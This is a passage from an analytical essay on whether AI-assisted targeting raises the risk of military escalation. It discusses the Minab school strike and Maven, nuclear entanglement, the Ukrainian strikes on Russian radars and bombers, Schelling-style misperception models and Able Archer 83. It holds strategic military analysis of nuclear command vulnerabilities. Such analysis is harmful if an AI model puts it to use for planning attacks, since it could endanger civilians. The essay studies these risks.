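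The officials said the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes. Some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and argues there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added checks for such flaws to Maven.

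Much of the coverage goes further than this evidence. NDTV's headline attributed the strike to an AI "kill chain", but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautioned that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). There is also no public evidence that a classifier mislabelled the school or that a language model wrote a false summary of it. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to preselected lists of verified targets, which suggests that the site may have been on a list before any software ranked it. It is not known how long anyone looked at the file.

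The strike on the school in Minab is better evidence about how wrong targets get chosen than about escalation. The United States and Israel had begun a huge air campaign that same morning, so it is difficult to separate Iran's reaction to the strike from its reaction to the war.

### Process or pace

Crootof blames the way the Pentagon selects targets. American forces killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015, and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. She argues that in both cases operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce such errors and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but most of that work ended under Hegseth. Crootof accepts that AI can multiply mistakes,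 but she thinks this makes a well-designed process more important and that blaming the technology would excuse the institution.

Other critics think the speed itself is the danger. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. On this view, a commander can have the authority to reject a target but not enough time to find a reason to do so. The officials behind Bloomberg's account gave this argument some support by listing the compressed timetable and the overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike.

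The process explanation better fits the origin of the Minab error. The record had been wrong for years, and several reviews had failed to correct it. A few more hours in February might have produced another review that also failed to correct it. Pace better explains why commanders went ahead despite the warnings. But the demand for an overwhelming first day came from the Trump administration, and Maven made it easier to meet.

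The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the software. If preparing the lists had taken hours, the administration might have accepted fewer targets, or staff might have rushed to prepare the same number by hand. Even a shorter list might have included the school, because the Revolutionary Guard's naval forces were among CENTCOM's top priorities and the site was recorded as belonging to them.

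### Whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people

The Afghan record also supports a case for AI. People often misidentify targets, especially when they are tired, hurried or convinced in advance. Software does not tire during a long shift, and it can compare every site on a list with last week's imagery, which no staff could do by eye for a thousand targets. At Minab, a program that checked for new walls and play markings could have sent the file back to an analyst. The Pentagon's 2022 plan called for AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians. Fewer errors can serve military aims too. In the research that Crootof cites, special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

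The old comparison of 60 per cent with 84 per cent does not refute this. It compared the software with analysts, but the practical choice is whether to give analysts the software. Software that is worse than analysts on average can still improve their results if it catches errors they miss. The published summary also gives no information on how rushed the analysts were.

Even if AI lowers the error rate per strike, a force may hit more wrong targets because it makes more strikes. Suppose a force makes 300 strikes a day and 2 per cent hit the wrong object, which is six a day. If AI halves the error rate and triples the number of strikes, the force hits nine wrong targets a day. The chance that one of these errors widens the war has probably gone up.

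Some of the missing evidence already exists. The Pentagon's report and Maven's logs could show when the school entered the system, whether a person or a program recommended it, whether the screen displayed the age of the data, and how long each reviewer had the file open. In October the House defence bill contained a provision requiring the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was unfinished.

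To compare AI with people more generally, researchers would need to know what share of strikes hit the wrong object with and without AI help, at a similar tempo and against similar targets. Outside investigators would have to do some of the counting, because a force's own damage assessments can miss such errors.

An experiment could better separate the effects of speed and software. Researchers would take several hundred old target files and plant known errors in some of them, such as a school inside a former barracks. They would then divide analysts into four groups, with or without the software, and with ten minutes or two hours per file. If the hurried groups missed far more of the planted errors whether or not they had the software, pace would be the main cause. If the groups with the software missed more even when they had two hours, the software would be making people careless. If hurried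 analysts caught more errors with the software than without it, the case for AI would hold for individual strikes, but a force would still have to decide how many strikes to attempt in a day.

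## Correct strikes on strategically significant targets

A force that never misidentified a target could still widen a war by destroying what it aimed at, because some targets matter to an adversary or a third state for reasons that have little to do with the fighting. Strategists have studied the nuclear version of this problem since the early 1980s, and their work is the best starting point for judging whether AI targeting makes it worse.

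### Where the extra meaning comes from

A target can matter beyond the battlefield because a nuclear force depends on it. A radar, fuel depot or radio mast may mainly serve conventional units but also help a government detect a nuclear attack or order a response.

A command bunker is strategically significant because of who is inside. Killing a head of government may throw an army into confusion, but it may also remove the only person who could order that army to stop. A leader who thinks the enemy is trying to kill him also has less to lose from a wider war.

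Striking a foreign-owned target can bring a new belligerent into the conflict. A company from a neutral state may own a grain terminal in an enemy port and have engineers living on the site. A shipping insurer might know this even if the information is missing from the military database.

Other places matter as symbols. In the spring of 1945, the American committee choosing targets for the atomic bomb favoured Kyoto, a large industrial city that earlier raids had barely touched. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, removed it from the list because it was Japan's ancient capital and a centre of its religion and art. He feared that destroying it would embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Soviet Union after the war. The committee had its facts right, but its criteria did not include the political consequences that Stimson feared.

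### How conventional fighting wears down nuclear forces

When NATO was planning for a conventional war with the Soviet Union, Barry Posen (1982) warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* that such a war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) extended the argument to land, air and naval warfare. He described nuclear escalation as a possible "natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting that could occur without an accident or any prior wish to use nuclear weapons.

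Submarines are the clearest example. The Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines in the Barents Sea, where its attack submarines guarded them. In a conventional war, NATO would have had reason to sink the attack submarines because they threatened convoys crossing the Atlantic. But each loss would have left the missile submarines less protected, and a NATO crew that misjudged a sonar contact might have sunk a missile submarine by mistake. After a few weeks, the Soviet Union could have lost much of its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability) before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

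The US Navy's plans in the 1980s went further and called for deliberately hunting the missile submarines. Posen told Filipoff, in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, that this would have turned the conventional phase of the war into the opening of an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. He feared that Moscow might use a nuclear weapon as a warning to back off. He would have relied on the barriers of sensors and submarines between the Soviet bases and the Atlantic, and kept the offensive in reserve. Supporters of the Navy's plan thought that threatening the missile submarines would help deter a Soviet attack. Posen knows of no research in Soviet archives that settles the matter.

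In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, James Acton (2018), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, shifted attention from the weapons to the equipment that warns of an attack and carries orders. He argued that conventional weapons can increasingly reach this equipment, even in space or far from the fighting. Some of it has both nuclear and conventional uses. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also cue defences against conventional missiles, and Chinese air-defence radars help protect both nuclear and conventional forces.

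Acton's own summary, the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that aims to weaken conventional operations but also weakens nuclear ones. He describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to escalation:

- In "misinterpreted warning", the victim takes the attack for preparation for nuclear use. Russia might attack American warning satellites because US defences were shooting down its conventional missiles over Europe. Washington might conclude that Russia was clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike.
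- In "crisis instability", the victim thinks the attacker is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. It might threaten nuclear use or send its mobile missiles out of their bases, and the attacker might take that dispersal as aggressive.
- In the closing of the "damage-limitation window", the victim loses equipment that it would need to limit the harm from a nuclear war. The United States would rely on sensors to find enemy mobile missiles and to guide its missile defences. If China began destroying those sensors, Washington might feel that it had to act before they were gone.

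The damage-limitation case best isolates the target's significance from the attacker's intent. Washington could believe that China had only conventional aims and still worry, because it would have lost the sensors either way. Reassurance about China's aims would help more in the other two cases.

### A war over Taiwan

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) applied Posen's reasoning to a conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan. *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (Talmadge 2021), testimony to a congressional commission, described several operations that American planners would probably want for ordinary military reasons, each of which would also affect China's nuclear forces.

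| American operation | Conventional purpose | Effect on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Attack DF-21 missile units | Stop conventional missile attacks | Nuclear units belong to the same bases and may share roads, depots and communications |
| Attack DF-26 missile launchers | Stop conventional missile attacks | Every launcher can also fire a nuclear missile |
| Disable very-low-frequency transmitters on the coast | Cut off Chinese attack submarines | Leaders also lose contact with their missile submarines |
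| Sink attack submarines | Protect American ships | Missile submarines lose their escorts |
| Destroy coastal radars and air defences | Let aircraft reach conventional targets | Aircraft also gain a route towards nuclear forces |

An image classifier could label every one of these objects correctly. The DF-26 poses a particular problem because crews can reportedly switch it quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads. A planner who wanted to destroy only China's conventional DF-26 launchers and spare the nuclear ones might find no difference between them. The Pentagon has recognised part of the problem. In its 2019 report on China, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* (2020), it conceded that attacks on the command centres of conventional missile forces could "inadvertently degrade" nuclear command.

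Talmadge does not expect any single operation to alarm Beijing enough to use nuclear weapons. China keeps its intercontinental missiles deep inland, and its leaders may already regard their missile submarines as vulnerable. The danger is that losses accumulate while Chinese leaders have poor information and can see only that their nuclear forces are shrinking. They might then use a nuclear weapon against an American air base or over an empty stretch of sea to halt the campaign. She still considers the absolute risk of Chinese nuclear use very low.

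Talmadge's main historical evidence is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders initially dismissed Soviet nuclear threats, but later became convinced on three occasions that an attack was imminent, and put their small nuclear force on alert. Moscow had never intended to carry out the threat. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, points out that China was then emerging from the worst of the Cultural Revolution and that historians have not fully explored the archives. She praises Talmadge's military analysis but finds much less evidence about how China's present leaders would think, which Talmadge considers the decisive question.

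China's forces have also changed since Talmadge wrote. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon estimates China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and was on course for more than 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos. According to Erickson (2025), the same Pentagon report describes a Chinese warning system that can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and raise the alarm in three to four minutes.

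A larger arsenal should make China less worried about losing a few launchers, but its silos make its warning system more important. An enemy knows where the silos are, so China may have to fire the missiles in them before incoming warheads arrive, which it can do only if its sensors are working. Ten years ago, losing a warning radar to an attack would have mattered less because China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later. Now it could leave more than 100 missiles exposed.

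### Whether leaders would really go nuclear

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) reject much of this reasoning. They argue that it depends on the "use it or lose it" idea that a government would fire its nuclear weapons because it fears losing them. Such a government could instead negotiate, keep fighting conventionally, hide its mobile missiles in tunnels or send its submarines to sea. Firing a nuclear weapon at the United States would invite the attack it feared, since the United States could absorb the strike and retaliate.

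They also doubt that a government would have time to act. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 kilometres in six minutes, which is hardly enough time to identify the aircraft, reach the national leadership and launch a missile. They even see a benefit in entanglement, because dual-purpose missiles make a disarming strike less tempting by giving an attacker more launchers to destroy. They find no case of dual-purpose systems leading to nuclear use in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan, which fought again in May 2025.

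The six-minute calculation addresses the fear of a single incoming bomber. It has little bearing on a campaign that destroys radars and transmitters over several weeks, when leaders would have plenty of time to consider their options. The argument about incentives is stronger. Talmadge has to assume that leaders would see a limited nuclear strike as their least bad choice, even though they might then lose their remaining weapons.

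Other specialists share these doubts. Wu examined the survivability of China's forces and command system in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2021) and judged the risk "extremely low", provided both sides showed restraint. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, wrote in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that the chances of nuclear use were very small. He objected to Talmadge's assumption that the United States would immediately begin a full-scale air and missile assault.

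Much of the disagreement is only about nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa say that instead of using nuclear weapons, a threatened government might put its forces on alert, hint at nuclear use or attack satellites. Those responses could also be escalations. Acton also thinks nuclear threats are more likely than nuclear use. The critics have good grounds for thinking that destroying a radar would rarely lead to nuclear use, but they have not ruled out that it would widen the war.

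Confidence that a war will stay limited can be dangerous. Cunningham and Fravel (2019), in *Dangerous Confidence?*, found that Chinese strategists generally expected a war with the United States to stay non-nuclear, which might make them slow to notice that it was escalating toward nuclear use. American strategists worried more about escalation, but were also more confident that a nuclear exchange could remain limited.

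### What AI adds

The argument that AI raises the risk depends on four premises. First, AI increases the number of targets a force strikes. Second, some of those targets are strategically significant. Third, their significance is missing from the data or from the system's objective because it is secret, political or changing. Fourth, the people reviewing the targets will not supply the missing knowledge in time.

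We do not yet know from experience whether the conclusion is right. Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is too little evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability. The premises can still be examined separately.

**More targets.** US forces hit roughly 13,000 targets in Iran, and nobody outside the military knows how many of those they would have hit without AI. The supply of missiles and aircraft also limits how many targets a force can hit. But a faster force probably strikes different targets as well as more of them. Planners who can attack only 50 targets a day can concentrate on the ones they have studied for years, but at 1,000 a day they have to include places that few analysts know much about.

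AI may also increase the share of targets that belong to nuclear forces. SIPRI expects AI to help attackers find mobile missiles, submarines and command posts. But SIPRI still expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, because destroying scattered and hardened targets takes many weapons. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more vulnerable. Horowitz suggests that states are more likely to automate their nuclear systems in dangerous ways if they doubt their ability to retaliate, so a successful AI-enabled campaign could make the next crisis worse.

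Few would dispute that some military targets are strategically significant, but nobody knows how common they are. The way software ranks targets could increase their share of the targets a force strikes. A radar that feeds several networks will usually seem more valuable than one that feeds a single missile battery. If one of those networks warns of nuclear attack, a system that ranks radars by military value may put the one most dangerous to strike near the top.

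A targeting system may lack data on a target's strategic significance, which is much easier to record for some objects than for others. Analysts have published the locations of Russia's large early-warning radars, and staff could put them on a restricted-target list in an afternoon. Religious shrines and foreign embassies are similarly easy to record. If a system did not recognise one of these, the fault would be in its database, and its owner could fix it.

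A language model could extend such lists. It can read newspapers, company registers and local histories in many languages, and it may identify a modest house as the birthplace of a country's founder when the targeting officer does not. Suppose one of 1,000 proposed targets is significant, and a model catches nine in ten significant targets while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 50 files, usually including the significant one, and staff could read those closely instead of skimming all 1,000. But almost every flag would be false, and staff who had dismissed 200 in a row might also dismiss a correct one.

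Lists and models cannot supply facts that an adversary has kept secret. China has no reason to publish which DF-26 units hold nuclear warheads, and Talmadge notes that China may want the uncertainty to deter attacks on all of them. A model also cannot look up a threshold that a government has not yet thought about. It could forecast one, but its users would have few past cases to check the forecast against.

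A target's importance can also depend on what the attacker has already destroyed. Suppose six radars cover a country's northern approach, and any four are enough. The attacker can destroy two without opening a gap, but destroying a third opens one, even though that radar is identical to the first two. A system that assesses each radar separately will never mark any of them as significant. Software could keep count more reliably than a tired staff officer, but someone would have to enter the minimum of four, which the defender would try to conceal.

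A system with good information can still have the wrong objective. The Kyoto committee ranked cities by size and industry, so knowing more about Kyoto's temples would not have moved the city down the list. Similarly, if software ranks targets by how much striking them would weaken the enemy's air defences, a note about a target's role in nuclear warning has no effect unless the ranking gives it some weight or the screen brings it to the commander's attention. SIPRI warns that an opaque recommendation may leave out this kind of context.

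**Reviewers are unlikely to recognize a target's strategic significance in time.** Specialists could review large fixed sites, including every known warning radar and submarine transmitter, years before a war. However, Acton found that often no single Pentagon office was responsible for managing the risk of inadvertent escalation, and he proposed giving that responsibility to one senior official, probably the under secretary for policy. Posen similarly said that civilian policymakers seldom examined operational plans during the Cold War and probably still do not. Without that peacetime work, an officer who has ten minutes to review a file labelled "radar" is unlikely to work out the radar's strategic role.

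Time matters more for a mobile launcher or a convoy that will be gone in an hour. The four premises fit that kind of target best, particularly if its significance is secret or depends on earlier losses. They fit poorly for a well-known radar station that has stood in the same place for 15 years.

### One target in a thousand

Suppose that one target in 1,000 has some significance that does not appear in any file. By the same calculation as for the twelve air-defence sites, a force that makes 1,000 independent strikes has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of hitting at least one such target. The rate is invented, and a different rate would change the result.

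| Number of strikes | If one target in 1,000 is significant | If one in 10,000 is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 13,000 | More than 99.9% | 73% |

Significant targets tend to come in groups, so the strikes would not be independent. If ten radars feed the same nuclear warning centre, an attacker that hits one will probably hit the others the same night. Suppose all targets came in groups of ten, with one group in 1,000 significant. Then 1,000 strikes would give only 100 independent chances of hitting a significant group, and the probability of hitting any significant target would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. But if the attacker hit a significant group, the defender would lose ten significant targets at once, which would be far more alarming than losing one.

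An adversary's protest after the first strike might persuade the attacker to spare similar sites, which would lower the risk of escalation from later strikes. A ranking system that favours well-connected radars would raise that risk.

Hitting a strategically significant target does not necessarily widen the war. If one strike in 1,000 hit such a target, and one in 20 of those hits led to escalation, a government that judged each strike separately would see a risk of one in 20,000. The risk of at least one escalation would be about 5 per cent over 1,000 independent strikes and about 48 per cent over 13,000.

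### Three deliberate attacks

Since 2024, attackers have struck Russian warning radars, Russian strategic bombers and Iran's supreme leader, knowing why each target mattered. These cases therefore cannot show how often an AI system would miss a target's significance. They offer some evidence of what happens after such a strike, but they probably understate the danger of hitting such a target unknowingly. A government that attacks a sensitive target on purpose has usually considered how the enemy will react and decided that it can live with the result.

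Ukrainian drones attacked two stations in Russia's strategic early-warning system in late May 2024. Liang (2024) reported damage to at least one radar antenna in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*. Acton (2024) judged in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that the radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, had suffered severe damage. The drone that attacked the other station, at Orsk, reportedly flew 1,800 kilometres, according to the Kyiv Independent's *WP: US concerned about Ukrainian strikes on early-warning radars on Russian soil*.

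Washington told Kyiv it was worried about the attacks, according to *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), a Washington Post report in the Anchorage Daily News. An American official said the sites had not supported Russia's war against Ukraine, but that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack, according to Espreso's *US concerned about Ukraine's strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024). The Post also described the stations as providing conventional air defence. If they did, Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them, even though Washington saw them mainly as part of Russia's nuclear forces.

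Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons or attack NATO. Its published doctrine already listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response as possible grounds for nuclear use, so damage to one or two radars evidently did not meet that condition. But Russia had other radars, and Ukraine had no nuclear missiles to send through the gap. The same damage during a war with the United States could have looked far more threatening. The threshold for nuclear use may therefore depend on who attacks as well as what they hit. Russia issued a revised doctrine that November, and SIPRI links its mention of drones to Russian concern about drone incursions.

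On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable aircraft directly. Its security service hid small drones in lorries, had the lorries driven deep into Russia and launched 117 drones near several bomber bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Pilots flew the drones remotely, but according to Ukrainian accounts, AI took over guidance if a drone lost its signal. If so, AI helped the drones reach aircraft that people had chosen long before, and it did not have to judge whether they were worth attacking.

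Russia had used these bombers to launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, which gave Kyiv an obvious reason to destroy them, but they could also carry nuclear weapons. Over the following days, Russia launched large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities and described them as retaliation. It had been bombing those cities for more than three years, so it is hard to tell how much of this it would have done anyway. Most of Russia's nuclear force is on land-based missiles and submarines, which the strikes did not touch. A country that lost a comparable share of a much smaller arsenal might have reacted differently.

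The absence of nuclear retaliation is reassuring, but there have been few such attacks. Even if an adversary had tolerated five similar strikes in a row, those results alone could not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a risk of nuclear retaliation as high as 45 per cent for each strike. Hardly anyone thinks the true risk is near that. The main reasons for thinking it is low are the ones Kroenig and Massa give about the consequences of nuclear war, and these do not depend on the evidence from Ukraine's drone strikes.

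The opening attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its response provides no evidence about nuclear thresholds. As with the school in Minab, it is also impossible to separate that response from Iran's reaction to the rest of the campaign. Iran did not give in, and its forces were still attacking American ones nine months later. They might have kept fighting even if Khamenei had lived. But his death removed the person with the most authority to order them to stop, and his successors had to decide whether to seek peace with the governments that had killed him.

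## Limited operations taken for the start of a larger attack

In the version of the twelve-site scenario where B misread the strike, its leaders lost a dozen minor radars and had to decide quickly whether more attacks were coming. The damage would have looked the same whether the strike was limited or the start of a larger attack.

### Why aims are hard to read from actions

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Jervis set out fourteen hypotheses about how governments misjudge one another. The first is that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational, because evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous and that state may be trying to deceive. Churchill and Chamberlain both fitted each Nazi action into a fixed view of Hitler, but Churchill's view was correct.

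The same evidence can support two explanations. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' initial course seemed to confirm this. But the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which Germany then carried out. B's leaders could make the opposite mistake by taking the destroyed radars as proof of a major attack, without considering how often a limited operation would also destroy them.

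Attackers also overestimate how clear their intentions are. Jervis suggests that people who have spent a long time on a plan expect others to see the pattern in it. Early in the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each knew its own limits and the reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side could see them. Neither could bomb as accurately as it thought, which obscured the limits further. If A deliberately spares 48 of B's 60 coastal radars, B's commanders can see that the 48 are still standing, but they can't tell whether A chose to spare them or just hasn't attacked them yet.

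Jervis also proposes that governments tend to overestimate how hostile other states are and how coordinated their actions are. He supports these ideas with historical examples and psychology experiments, so they are tendencies rather than laws. He adds that suspicion can be reasonable when trusting a hostile state would do more harm than quarrelling with a friendly one. B's leaders could therefore start an unnecessary war even if their suspicion was reasonable.

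### How fear of attack can feed on itself

B's leaders may also worry that A expects them to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND paper that he later included in a book (Schelling, 1980). He uses the example of a householder who meets a burglar when both have guns. Each might prefer that nobody shoots, but still shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

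Schelling found that such fears do not keep multiplying if both sides calculate carefully and know the same facts. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Holding back is still worth 0.64 to each, compared with 0.4 for attacking. Both can work this out, so both hold back, and the extra layers of suspicion add nothing to the original risk. If the chance that one side will attack irrationally rises above 50 per cent, the other has reason to attack first, and war becomes certain.

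Fallible warning systems change this result. A system may miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If B's leaders become more afraid of a surprise attack, they will demand less evidence before responding, which makes them more likely to respond to a false alarm. A then has more to fear from B and may lower its own standard of evidence.

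This can multiply the risk. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4 per cent, double the original risk. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 per cent. In Schelling's model, the chances can either settle like this or spiral without settling, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

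### What AI adds

The size of an attack used to be a better clue to its purpose. Planning hundreds of strikes for one night took a large staff and a lot of time, so a government was unlikely to do it for a minor aim. AI reduces both the staff and the time needed. A might strike all twelve radars in the same minute because that is safest for its pilots, but B's commanders might see the coordination as evidence of a larger plan, especially if they remember how the 2026 Iran war began.

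Air defences and communications are sensible early targets in both limited and major operations, and planning software designed to minimise aircraft losses will tend to target them first. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts worry that American advances in AI could overwhelm their air defences and leave commanders less time to respond. Attacks on communications also make misunderstandings harder to correct, because the defender's leaders may be unable to reach the units that could tell them the attack has stopped.

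A drone swarm is harder to interpret than a formation of bombers. A radar operator who sees 300 objects may not know how many are armed, how many are decoys and how many are only taking pictures. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes Chinese plans to use AI-coordinated swarms to overwhelm enemy defences. Such a swarm might clear the way for an attack on one depot or for an invasion. The defender also learns little from the swarm about the attacker's determination, because a government that sends drones is not risking its pilots.

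Faster planning can remove pauses in which an attacker might show restraint. When each round of air strikes takes days to plan, the defender may have time to notice that the attacks have stopped, and both governments have time to exchange messages. A commander with faster software can still pause on purpose, but a pause lets the enemy repair its radars and move its launchers. The attacker also gives up more by pausing if it could have carried out another thousand strikes in those hours.

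The defender may also use AI to judge what is happening. A warning model has few real surprise attacks to learn from, so its designers rely on exercises, old wars and their own assumptions. AI Frontiers points out that a rival's AI is harder to assess than its ships or aircraft, which analysts can count. A warning model could therefore be tuned to methods the other side no longer uses.

In *The Machine Beneath*, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, present a fictional scenario in which two such systems start a war. A Chinese vessel sinks after a collision in the South China Sea, and China's advisory system begins raising the readiness of supply, cyber and space systems. The American system interprets this as possible preparation for a strike and recommends a show of force. The Chinese system interprets the show of force as preparation for an attack and recommends striking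 first. Human leaders approve every use of force, and nuclear war follows within two hours. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but each system's warning is based on real activity by the other side, and the war starts without either system malfunctioning.

A false warning is most dangerous when nuclear forces can launch quickly. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes of an attack warning. India normally stores its warheads apart from its launchers, which gives its leaders more time to discover that a warning is false.

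### An outdated picture of the attacker

The risk from an outdated warning model can be calculated for the twelve-site scenario. Before the raid, B's leaders think that any attack by A would have a 10 per cent chance of being major. They believe that A would open 80 per cent of major attacks and 20 per cent of limited ones with strikes that blind B's radars.

Of 1,000 hypothetical attacks by A, B estimates that 100 are major and 900 are limited. Strikes that blind B's radars accompany 80 of the major attacks and 180 of the limited ones, 260 in all. An attack that includes such strikes therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of being major, or about 31 per cent.

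But A now plans its operations with AI, which has made blinding strikes common in limited operations too. Of the 900 limited operations, 540 (60 per cent) include them. This means that 80 of the 620 operations with blinding strikes, or about 13 per cent, are the start of a larger attack. B's leaders calculate correctly but reach the wrong figure because their information about A's methods is out of date.

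The error matters only if it changes what B does. Schelling's rule for this decision compares the loss from attacking needlessly with the loss from failing to attack when the threat is real. Suppose B would lose three times as much by waiting for a real attack as by starting a needless war. If the chance of a major attack is *p* and the loss from a needless war is 1, the expected loss is 3*p* from waiting and 1 − *p* from striking first. These are equal when *p* is 25 per cent, so B strikes first at any higher estimate. B therefore strikes at 31 per cent but would have waited at 13 per cent, which means the outdated picture causes the war.

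| B's initial estimate of a major attack | Estimate after blinding strikes, outdated picture | Estimate after blinding strikes, correct picture |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 7% |
| 10% | 31% | 13% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 63% | 36% |

The error changes what B does only if B's initial estimate is between about 8 and 20 per cent. Below that range, B waits even with the outdated picture, and above it, B strikes even with the correct one.

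B could also overreact by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose its leaders learn that A has cut their communications too, which they believe is also four times as common in major attacks as in limited ones. If they treat this as independent evidence, their estimate rises from 31 to 64 per cent. But if A's software always pairs attacks on radars with attacks on communications, they would learn nothing new from the second attack, and their estimate should stay at 31 per cent.

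Correcting B's mistaken view of blinding strikes would prevent the needless war. But if these strikes are routine, they no longer give much warning of a major attack, and B would also wait when one was coming. To protect itself, B might disperse its missiles at the start of every crisis, which could alarm A.

The threshold of 25 per cent is an assumption, and for nuclear use against a much stronger state it is probably far too low, as Kroenig and Massa's point about retaliation suggests. If a needless war were twice as bad as waiting when the attack was real, the threshold would be 67 per cent, and B would wait in every row of the table. A low threshold is more plausible for a conventional strike, such as one on the airfields from which A's next wave would fly. Fear could also lower the threshold. Johnson cites research suggesting that leaders take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make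 a gain.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders might have mistaken it for the start of an attack, even though it was not a strike. They had reason to be suspicious because the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union itself had used exercises to hide its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

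Much of the evidence for a near miss comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled telegrams of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases, and he concluded that Moscow feared a countdown to nuclear war. In 1990 an advisory board to the US president found that Washington might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", though it conceded the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw Soviet forces go on alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests his advice may have prevented an accidental nuclear war.

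In *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, Miles used files from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet leaders never seriously feared an attack. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Leaders who expected the exercise to conceal a nuclear attack would hardly have ended the alert then.

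The dispute continued after Miles's article. American documents published in February 2021 described Soviet air units in Central Europe preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons during the exercise. The following month, Miles still called the scare a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). Historians have disagreed even about basic facts such as the exercise's dates. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cited an American after-action report to correct the dates given by another sceptic, Gordon Barrass.

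Miles has the better evidence about the top leadership. Some American officials believed that Moscow was frightened, but their belief does not establish that it was, and the Soviet Politburo discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. However, the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and some of Miles's evidence comes from later interviews with Soviet officials, who may have wanted to appear calm. The alert, like the German ships in 1940, fits both explanations, because a military might prepare its aircraft out of real fear or as a routine precaution during a rival's exercise.

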